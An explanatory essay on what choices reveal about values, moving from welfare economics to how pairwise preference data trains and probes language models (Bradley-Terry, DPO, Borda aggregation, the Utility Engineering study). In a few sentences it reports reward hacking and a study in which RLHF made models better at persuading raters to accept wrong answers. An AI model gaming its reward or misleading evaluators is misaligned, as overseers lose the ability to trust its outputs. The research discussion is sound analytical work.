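Ruth's doctor has told her that coffee is the reason she sleeps badly. She still takes it over tea every morning, so by the choice definition she values it more. But we can also ask whether she wants to go on drinking it, whether it is good for her, and whether it is worth caring about. People use the word "value" in all these discussions, and it can refer to:

- what a person chooses
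- what a person wants
- what benefits that person
- what is right, or worth caring about

Economists often use a single preference ordering to describe a person's choices, reflect his interests, represent his welfare and summarise his idea of what should be done. Amartya Sen objected to this in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes. He wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these four things "must be a bit of a fool".

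The choice definition determines which option a person values, in the sense of choosing it, but not whether that option is good. Samuelson gave a similar warning in 1938, when he wrote that nothing in his paper touched on the problem of welfare economics, except by revealing a confusion in the traditional theory (quoted in Edelman 2021, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*).

### From choice to benefit

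To conclude that coffee is good for Ruth because she chose it, we need an argument like this one:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. They prefer what they believe is best for themselves.
3. Those beliefs are true.
4. So, of the options on offer, people choose the one that is best for them.

If a preference is only a pattern of choices, premise 1 is true by definition. We could also make premise 2 true by definition if we said that whatever people choose is in their interests. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, calls this "definitional egoism". Under this definition, an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. But we can't tell from this whether any of them is better off, because "interests" no longer has its usual meaning.

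The premises are sometimes false under the usual meaning. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) consider it obvious that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

Suppose a man with a cold buys a pill instead of a jar of honey because the pill is labeled as a cure, but it contains only sugar. He prefers the pill and wants what is best for himself, so only premise 3 fails. We can describe his options as he saw them, as with Sam's wasabi, and correctly say that he values a cure above honey. But that gives us no reason to think the pill did him any good.

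Premise 2 fails when people act on principle against their own interests. Sen distinguishes *sympathy* from *commitment* with an example quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping it will make you feel better. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Sen says commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

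A sceptic might say that committed people must get some satisfaction from what they do, or they wouldn't do it. To test this, we could offer a campaigner against torture a pill that would make her forget about torture. If she only wanted to feel better, the pill would work as well as ending torture, so if she refuses it, she probably wants something else. But she might also refuse because she is afraid of side effects, so we would have to ask her why. Sen thought that evidence of commitment had to come partly from introspection and discussion, not just from observing choices.

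Acting from commitment doesn't make a choice right, either. A fanatic who gives up a comfortable life to persecute his neighbours may also be sacrificing his own interests to his principles.

A smoker who wishes she could stop takes a cigarette whenever she can, although she knows it harms her. Which premise fails in her case depends on what we mean by "prefer". In Hausman's sense, her preference includes her craving, so she prefers to smoke and premise 2 fails. If we mean what she wants on reflection, she prefers not to smoke and premise 1 fails. Sen would describe her as having a ranking of rankings. Her ranking puts smoking above not smoking, but she would rather have the opposite one. When she takes a cigarette, we learn only about the ranking she has.

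Social pressure can hide what people want even if all three premises are true. Timur Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) considers a man who joins a riot against the government. We can infer that he would rather riot than not, but not that he wants a change of government. He may have thought it was dangerous not to join. If he was right, all three premises hold, because he preferred to riot, believed that this was best for him, and was correct. Premise 1 fails only if we take him to have chosen a new government.

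Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes Kuran's later definitions. A person's *private preference* is the one he would express without social pressure, and *preference falsification* means conveying a different one to others. The same people might therefore vote for a proposal by a show of hands and against it in a secret ballot. The choice definition allows for both results because it applies to choices made in particular circumstances, but we can't use it to decide which vote shows what people want.

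### Who else should decide?

Someone who relies on choices can accept all these cases and ask who should judge instead. If the waiter refuses to bring Ruth coffee because it is bad for her sleep, he is being paternalistic. He also knows less than she does about how tired she is and how much she enjoys coffee. A government official deciding for millions of people knows even less about each of them. People's choices may be a poor guide to what is good for them but still a better guide than anyone else's guess.

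This is a strong reason to let people choose, but not to think that whatever they choose is good for them. For example, the waiter can bring Ruth the coffee while believing that she is making a mistake.

Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that the best reason to satisfy people's preferences is that those preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people, and that there is little reason to satisfy them when they aren't. This lets us use preferences as evidence without first deciding what welfare consists of. But to find out when the evidence is good, we need some other way to tell whether people are better off.

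Sometimes it is also unclear what respecting people's choices would involve. DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* discusses an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge*, in which Carolyn can change what people eat by rearranging the food in a cafeteria. Suppose Joe takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. Carolyn has to put something at the front, and she can't decide what by respecting Joe's choice, because his choice depends on what she puts there.

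### What people would choose if they knew more

One way to improve on actual choices is to ask what people would choose if they were better informed. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three theories on which people are better off when they get what they prefer. The first counts their actual preferences, the second counts the preferences they could form with accurate information and careful judgement, and the third counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends the second theory.

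This deals well with the sugar pill, because the man would not have bought it if he had known what was in it. It doesn't help with the campaigner, who may know all the facts and still choose what is worse for her. It's also not clear that it helps with the smoker, who has read the warning on the packet.

Joe may know all about nutrition too. Hausman supposes that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of eating cake, and that he deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. If so, he really prefers the fruit. But Infante and colleagues, whose reply DesRoches describes, point out that Joe may also think small pleasures and spontaneity have a place in life. He gives these more weight when looking at the cake, and his waistline more weight when looking in the mirror. We could not find out which of these judgements is the mistake by learning more about cake.

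DesRoches replies that Joe may have a stable commitment to his health, one he approves of on reflection. If he has also adopted a plan for eating healthily, taking the cake is a mistake by his own standards. This is plausible for people who have such commitments, though DesRoches doesn't claim that everyone has one for every choice. But an observer could not discover Joe's commitment from a single choice between cake and fruit.

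### When choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without looking for true preferences behind people's choices. In their view, choices can guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Their rule is roughly that x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Ruth makes these choices:

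| Menu | Ruth takes |
|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | Coffee |
| Tea, juice | Tea |
| Coffee, juice | Juice |
| Coffee, tea, juice | Coffee |

Two of the menus contain both coffee and tea, and she takes coffee from each, so coffee is better for her than tea. Two menus contain both tea and juice. She takes tea from one and coffee from the other, but never juice, so tea is better for her than juice. When coffee and juice are both available, she takes juice from the two-drink menu and coffee from the three-drink menu, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

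This relation isn't transitive, since coffee is better than tea and tea is better than juice, but coffee isn't better than juice. We can still use it to pick the best drink on the full menu, which is coffee, because coffee is the only drink with nothing better on the menu. If only coffee and juice are available, both count as best, although Ruth always takes the juice.

Without the menu of three, the rule would put coffee above tea, tea above juice and juice above coffee. Bernheim and Rangel avoid such circles by assuming that we know what the person would choose from every finite menu. If some options formed a circle, the person could not choose any of them from a menu of just those options, because a better one would always be available. But the person does choose something from every menu, so there can't be a circle. The choice definition uses only pairs, so it doesn't give us enough information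 to apply this argument.

Under this rule, whatever someone takes from a menu also counts as one of the best options on it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property distinguishes fewer options as better or worse. But the same property prevents the rule from correcting choices. If the smoker takes a cigarette at every opportunity, the rule counts smoking as better for her than not smoking, and her wish to stop makes no difference because it isn't a choice. If she leaves her cigarettes at home one morning, the rule no longer ranks either option above the other.

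Bernheim and Rangel consider a similar case, in which someone chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because temptation had no part in it. Others would trust the later one, because we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel think the choices alone can't settle which to trust. They let an economist leave out choices people made when confused or manipulated, which could include buying the sugar pill, but they want the economist to justify each exclusion.

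They also suggest including a feature in the description of an option only if it would stay the same when someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it for you. But Maurice would feel cowardly if he chose to stay at home instead of climbing, and he would have no reason to if a travel agent had booked him a week at home. By this test "home" is a single option, so his choices between pairs of holidays still form a circle. To apply the rule to him, we would have to know which holiday he takes when all three are available.

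### Two people and one cup of coffee

Even if each person's choices perfectly reflected what was good for that person, we could not use them to compare one person's benefit with another's. Suppose the waiter has one cup of coffee and one cup of tea left. Ruth and Omar would both choose the coffee, and he wants to give it to whoever would benefit more. If he scores coffee as 1 and tea as 0 for each of them, the total is 1 whoever gets the coffee, so the scores can't help him decide.

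If he multiplies Ruth's scores by ten, they still fit all her choices, but the total is higher if she gets the coffee. If he multiplies Omar's scores instead, Omar should get it. Their choices fit both sets of scores equally well.

Choices among lotteries don't solve the problem, because the waiter would still have to choose a zero and a unit for each person separately. He could give everyone 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that they all care equally about getting their favourite.

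Asking Ruth and Omar what they would pay does not help either. If Ruth would pay £2 to exchange tea for coffee and Omar would pay only 20p, she may care more about coffee, or he may have less money. The waiter could ask a third customer to decide, but he would learn only which result that customer prefers.

We make such comparisons in ordinary life. If Ruth shrugs and Omar says that coffee is the only thing that helps his migraine, the waiter can reasonably give it to Omar. But he is using what they say, how they look and what he knows about migraines. Anyone who adds up many people's choices, including AI developers who pool raters' judgements, has to decide how much weight to give each person.

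### Values as what people look for

Edelman suggests looking at what happens before a choice. When he says something witty to his colleagues, he chooses it over other remarks. But he had already decided to look for witty things to say, and he thinks this earlier decision reveals more about him. He calls looking for a certain kind of thing in a certain kind of situation an *attentional policy*.

Edelman counts such a policy as a value only if the person sees it as part of something good and doesn't follow it just to get a result. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and would presumably be glad to let a machine do it. Someone who has decided to be honest with friends may think honesty is part of a good friendship. She would not want a clone to be honest on her behalf, even if her friendships would benefit just as much.

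In one of Edelman's examples, Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children. She also believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have considered many, and Edelman would call the job a *meaningful choice*. If she had been looking for any job that would feed her family, he would attribute her choice to a difficult situation rather than to her values. He proposes counting only meaningful choices when we calculate people's welfare.

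He recognises that people's choices are useful data because they are detailed, cover most areas of life, show what people put first when it matters, and are easy to collect. His account handles detail well. For example, two people may both value honesty, but one looks for feelings to share and the other for false impressions to correct.

His account may not apply as widely. Ruth may take coffee without having looked for anything. And if we leave out Janet's choice, we lose the information that she considers herself better off with the job, which matters if someone proposes to close the company. Edelman suggests treating choices like hers as a sign that people want better options, though he isn't sure how to include this in a calculation.

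Attention is limited, so someone who looks for witty things to say has less left for being kind or precise. Edelman concludes that attentional policies, like choices, reflect real priorities. But he would identify these policies mainly by interviewing people, and people's explanations can be unreliable, as the shoppers showed when they explained why they liked a jam they had rejected. He would check people's answers by asking about options they had recently noticed. He says his various tests almost always agree, but he reports no data.

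He concedes that his method is less simple. Anyone can choose one thing over another, and a receipt is easy to check, whereas his interviews require people to be introspective and articulate. He doesn't claim that they would work on a large scale. The interviewer would also have to judge on Janet's behalf whether she had searched widely enough for her choice to count, and people who rely on choices were trying to avoid such judgments.

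## Pairwise judgements in the training of AI systems

Choices between two options are much easier to collect than interviews about values, and AI developers collect them in large numbers. A *language model* is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. It first learns by predicting the next fragment of existing text, which teaches it to write plausible answers but not necessarily good ones. People can usually say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can give a formula for a good answer.

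The training procedure has four steps:

1. Developers give the language model a *prompt*, such as "How do I get coffee out of a wool jumper?", and it writes two answers.
2. A *rater*, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the better answer.
3. Developers use many such picks to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. They adjust it until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
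4. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The fourth step uses the reward model in place of the raters, who could never read all the answers. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to get high scores by exploiting them, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Developers therefore usually penalise the language model for writing too differently from how it wrote before this step.

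Developers can also train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization*, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

### From picks to scores

Raters don't always pick the same answer, so developers need a theory of how scores relate to picks that vary. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927. He suggested that the impression a thing makes on us varies from moment to moment, and that when we compare two things, we pick whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. If the impressions of x and y follow independent bell curves with averages μ and spreads σ, the chance of picking x is

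P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Most reward models use a similar formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, each answer has a score r, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)).

The odds of picking A over B are therefore e^(rA − rB) to 1. Suppose raters pick A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Each rate means odds of 3 to 1, which is a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. The scores of A and C then differ by about 2.2, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that raters will pick A over C 90% of the time. Thurstone's formula with equal spreads predicts 91%.

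Scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 fit these picks, and so do 102.2, 101.1 and 100, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 2.2 can therefore be interpreted only relative to the other scores.

Direct preference optimization uses the same formula with an implicit score, which depends on how much more likely the language model has become to write an answer since this training began. Suppose one answer has become three times as likely and another half as likely. If the method's scaling factor is 1, their scores are ln 3 and −ln 2. The formula then gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the first answer, which matches raters who pick it six times out of seven.

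### What the model adds to the choice definition

The choice definition only specifies which of two options an agent values more. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each answer has a score that doesn't depend on which other answer we compare it with. Nobody observes this score. A developer can think of it as something in the raters' minds or just as a summary of their picks, and the formula works either way.

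The model also assumes that picks vary in a particular way, so that equal differences in score always go with equal percentages. A large difference therefore shows how reliably raters pick one answer over the other, rather than how much is at stake. If 99% of raters pick an answer without a spelling mistake over an otherwise identical answer with one, the difference is 4.6. If raters split evenly over two pieces of advice about chest pain, the difference is zero, even if following one piece of advice would kill the patient. So these differences are not the strengths of preference that choices among lotteries are meant to measure.

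The Bradley-Terry model can approach but never exactly fit perfectly consistent choices, which are the simplest case for the choice definition. If Ruth takes coffee over tea every time, any finite scores still leave some chance that she will take the tea.

The third assumption is a strong form of transitivity. If raters pick A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, the model requires that they pick A over C exactly 90% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, the majority preferences still rank A above B above C, but no Bradley-Terry scores fit all three percentages.

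### What the records contain

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead of assuming that scores exist. Each record has a prompt, the picked answer and the rejected one. If A was picked in 30 of the 40 records that compare it with B for some prompt, the probability of A being preferred to B in those records is 75%. Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of such probabilities the *conditional preference distribution*. It contains all the information about preference in the records, and is undefined for pairs that nobody compared.

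Bradley-Terry scores fit these probabilities exactly when we can give each answer a positive number h such that, for every pair in the records,

(A's wins over B) / (B's wins over A) = h(A) / h(B).

The score of an answer is then the logarithm of its h.

Bradley-Terry scores always exist if, for each prompt, the picked and rejected answers come independently from two sources. Suppose answer A makes up 30% of the picked answers and 10% of the rejected ones, while answer B makes up 20% of each. Then 30% × 20% = 6% of all records have A picked and B rejected, and 20% × 10% = 2% have the reverse, so A is picked in 75% of the records that compare the two. An answer's score is the logarithm of its share of the picked answers divided by its share of the rejected ones, which gives ln 3 for A and 0 for B. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that if Bradley-Terry scores fit a set of probabilities,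 some pair of independent sources would produce the same probabilities.

A developer can ensure that the model fits well by taking all the picked answers from a good source and all the rejected ones from a bad source. But then no rater has compared anything, and the scores only reflect which source an answer probably came from. So a good fit is not evidence that the scores represent anyone's values. The model may also fit badly if someone makes each picked answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are closely related.

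When no scores fit the records exactly, the training procedure still returns some. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with enough data, it returns the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to those in the records. They measure closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is how much worse we predict outcomes if we use the wrong probabilities. Pairs that appear more often in the records have more weight in this measure.

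A test with artificial data started with probabilities that had exact scores, then changed them so that no scores fitted exactly but the closest ones stayed the same. With 131,072 records, training came close to those scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when exact scores existed and 6.6 when they didn't. More data reduces the error due to chance but can't remove the error due to using the wrong model.

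### Three equal scores from a circle

Suppose two thirds of raters pick A over B, two thirds pick B over C, and two thirds pick C over A. Three raters with the orders Condorcet described (ABC, BCA and CAB) would produce these majorities, although each rater's own choices are consistent. If developers collect the same number of picks for each pair, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equal.

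This is because the fit always makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If there are 300 picks for each pair, A wins 200 times against B and 100 times against C, for a total of 300 wins in 600 comparisons. B and C also win 300 each. Equal scores, whatever their common value, predict that every answer wins half its comparisons, which is 300. No unequal scores predict 300 wins for all three answers.

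The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although raters split two to one on all of them. The scores would be the same if raters were evenly divided on every pair, so no one could detect this circle from the scores alone.

The result changes if developers collect more picks for one pair. If they collect ten times as many for A and B as for each of the other two pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. Training would then push the language model towards A, even though two thirds of raters pick C over it. Developers can therefore decide which answer scores highest, perhaps without realising it, by choosing which pair to compare most often, much as the waiter could decide which drink Ruth ended up with by choosing which two to offer first.

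### Picking the best of several answers

Many records don't come from offering a rater two answers. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers, and a rater picks the best. Developers then pair this answer with the worst one, or with one of the others at random. The rater can be a person, a reward model or a language model (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*).

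If N is greater than two, the rater chose the best answer from a menu larger than a pair. Developers who record that choice as a preference over each of the other answers are assuming Sen's condition α, which implies that the rater would pick the same answer from any pair that includes it. The attraction effect is a reason to doubt this, since a bad answer among the N could act as a decoy.

Pukdee and colleagues assume that each answer has a true but hidden quality and that the rater always picks the best of N answers. They first consider a simplified case in which the rejected answer comes from a fresh draw. The resulting scores rank the answers correctly, but the differences between them depend on N. If there are many possible answers and each is rare, the odds that one beats another are roughly the ratio of their percentile ranks, raised to the power N − 1. For an answer better than 90%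 of what the language model writes and another better than 50%, the ratio is 1.8. The scores therefore give the first answer a 64% chance of winning if N is 2 and an 85% chance if N is 4. The answers and the rater are the same in both cases, so the larger difference in score doesn't mean that the rater values the first answer more highly.

In the usual procedure, both answers come from the same group of N, and the better one always wins. As with Ruth's coffee, training can then keep improving the fit by moving the scores further apart, unless developers limit them. With limits, the scores approach those of the simplified case as N grows.

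A larger N makes comparisons clearer but leaves fewer of them between middling answers. The earlier paper by Pukdee and colleagues describes the second problem as poor *connectivity*, meaning that the comparisons do little to link the answers whose scores we need. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets, then tested them on general-purpose prompts. Models trained on two safety-focused sets got 74% and 75% of the test pairs right. Training on a set with better connectivity to the test prompts gave 78%, and training on pairs from the same data set as the test gave 82%. But another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

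### Judging for someone else

Ruth drinks the coffee she takes, but a rater who picks an answer about wool jumpers probably has no stained jumper to use it on. If we apply the choice definition strictly, the rater has chosen between two clicks that lead to the same pay. We learn that the rater judged one answer to be better, which is closer to a stated preference than to a choice.

The judgement also depends on instructions. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when judging answers for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater could pick a helpful but risky answer under the first instructions and reject it under the second without any change in values.

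Raters also often see only part of what matters. An answer may contain a program that looks right but fails when someone runs it a week later. A rater who picks that answer is in the same position as Sam with the wasabi, and would have picked the other one if both had been described correctly.

Training on human feedback can lead raters to accept wrong answers more often, because it rewards whatever persuades them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge language models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

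Some chatbot developers show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Users have a stake in the result, since the question is their own. But they have usually read both answers before they pick, so choosing one doesn't mean giving up the other.

Having raters judge for someone else can be an advantage. A person who asks whether a business plan is sound may want to hear that it is, and a rater with no money in it may be better at recognising good advice. But developers who use raters for this reason are relying on their judgement about what is good, so they need evidence that this judgement is reliable. The fact that people chose a result isn't enough to justify it.

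### Many raters, one score

Raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced their training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In another 2022 study of such training, researchers at Anthropic agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time.

An agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. A rate of 73% would result if every pair had a better answer and each rater had an independent 84% chance of picking it. It would also result if raters were unanimous about 46% of pairs and evenly divided into two settled camps about the rest. Bradley-Terry scores don't show the reason either, since the formula uses only the percentage of picks for each pair, and an even split looks the same whether the raters form two settled camps or are all guessing. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang and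 colleagues found that most disagreements between raters came from things such as unclear prompts and differences of taste in style, so they can't all be careless mistakes.

When developers pool the picks of people who disagree, they are in effect holding an election. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Everyone judges every pair:

| Pair | Picks for the first | Picks for the second |
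|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60 | 40 |
| A or C | 60 | 40 |
| B or C | 100 | 0 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it would win an election decided by pairwise majorities. But raters picked B 140 times in total, A 120 times and C 40 times. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers in the order of these totals. The best fit gives B about 1.5, A about 1.2 and C 0, so training favours B, although most raters think A is the best answer.

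This amounts to the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century French voting rule in which each voter gives each option one point for every option they rank below it. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that training on pooled picks follows this rule when the records leave out relevant differences between raters. The Borda count may be reasonable, since it gives weight to the 40 raters who put A last, which a majority-based rule would not. But it is one rule among several, and a developer who fits a reward model adopts it, perhaps without considering any others.

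The pool also gives more weight to people who rate more, so someone who judges 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who judges 100. If developers compare some pairs more often than others, the result may not match the Borda count either.

Another approach is to learn a separate score for each of several values, along with the weight that each agent gives to each value, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents can then agree about which route is safer but disagree about how much safety matters. This would show developers what the raters disagree about, but the developers would still have to decide whose weights to use. So far, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route by road. They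 point out that many scoring functions can explain the same behaviour, so the inferred values may not be the ones that produced the choices.

### Models that allow circles

Two numbers per answer can represent a circle, which a single score can't. We can draw each answer as an arrow from a common centre, with the two numbers giving its length and direction. The logarithm of the odds that x beats y is then the product of the two lengths multiplied by the sine of the angle from x to y. If three arrows point in directions 120 degrees apart and the product of any two lengths is 0.8, each answer beats the next with odds of 2 to 1, which reproduces the three two-thirds majorities. Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a model of this kind for training language models in 2024, using more than two numbers per answer.

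When judgements can run in a circle, there may be no best answer to train towards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, proposes looking for a language model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other model. In the circle of three, that model gives each answer a third of the time. A rival that always answers A then wins two thirds of the time against B, a third against C and half against A, which averages to one half. Three equal Bradley-Terry scores, by contrast, would allow the language model to always answer A, and a rival that always answered C would then beat it two times out of three.

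It is hard to say how often these models are needed, because many datasets are collected in a way that rules out circular choices by a single rater. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers, then split each ranking into pairs, which guarantees that each rater's picks are transitive. Raters who see only one pair per prompt can't make circular choices either. Yi Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a language model compared other models' answers, its judgements were sometimes circular, so a model's place in the ranking depended on which rival the researchers used as the baseline.

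### Asking language models to choose

Researchers have also used forced pairwise choices to find out what language models themselves value. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two at a time as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond only with "A" or "B".

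The researchers tested 23 models. For each pair they collected 20 answers, ten in each order, and then fitted Thurstone's model. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers used only 8,965 for the fit, chosen mainly to separate outcomes that seemed close in utility. They then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the tested model's answers to other pairs.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the utilities predicted 92.0% of these answers, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o gave its more common answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random program's figure was 58.7%, above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. The utilities fit better for models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. In the largest models, according to Mazeika and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the groups of three they sampled formed a circle, compared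 with a quarter for coin flips.

This is good evidence that the answers are not random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But consistent choices are not enough to show this, since a person who always picks the drink whose name comes first in the alphabet is also perfectly consistent. To show that the utilities represent values, we need evidence that they influence the models' behaviour outside these questions.

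The models also don't receive what they choose when they answer, so a model that picks $5,000 over a coffee mug gets neither. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly asking for stated preferences. These answers therefore don't satisfy the choice definition, just as pressing a button doesn't satisfy it in the example of the mile and the hour.

### Always picking A

The answer sometimes depends on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it picked the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. When neither option was a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, tended to answer "B".

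If a model answers "A" whichever order the two outcomes are listed in, it has picked each outcome half the time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes utilities predict the answers much better.

A bias towards one letter would explain the same results. Suppose GPT-4o slightly prefers the car to $3,000, but its tendency to answer "A" is stronger than that preference. It would then answer "A" in both orders even though it isn't indifferent. Averaging would improve the fit in this case too, because it cancels the bias.

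A better test would add a small amount to the money, like the waiter's penny. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should pick $3,001 over the car whichever option is listed first. If it keeps answering "A" in both orders as the amount rises to $4,000, then either a bias toward the letter is overriding a preference or the two outcomes are incomparable for it. The three amounts in the published example are too far apart to settle this.

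Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options, rephrased the questions, and placed them after long passages about software. The utilities stayed much the same, which counts against the objection that the results come from one accidental phrasing. But every version made the model pick one of two outcomes, without the option to answer that it had no preference. That might matter a great deal for questions about whose life is worth more.

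In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the survey questions that researchers use to measure the cultural values of language models. They found that leading models' answers were highly unstable when the format of the questions changed.

### Ten lives for one

The best-known result of the utility study is that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues did not get this figure from a single answer. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

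U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(difference in b / a). With a difference of 0.46 and an a of 0.2, the rate is about 10. If a were 0.1, the same difference would give a rate of about 100. So a model that responds only weakly to the number of lives and has only a slight tendency to pick one country's name can seem to value some people far more than others. The exchange rate may still reflect a real bias, but its size depends heavily on the curve.

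Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that the utilities matter beyond forced choices. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the replies with the utilities they had fitted to the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from activity inside the larger models. Like the first recordings from monkeys' neurons, this shows that the activity is correlated with the choices, but not that it causes them.

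They also tried to change a model's utilities. They used a larger language model to simulate citizens with profiles from the US census, six for each question, and trained a small model to give these citizens' answers. Its agreement with the simulated majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If forced choices define preferences, the model's preferences changed. But the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of question, so the result doesn't show that they changed a state that also guides its other behaviour. In open questions, the small model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards.

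These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. A test closer to the choice definition would give a model what it picks. Researchers could offer it two tasks, have it carry out the one it chose, and vary the order, the labels and the effort involved. This would record what the model chooses when its answer affects what happens next.
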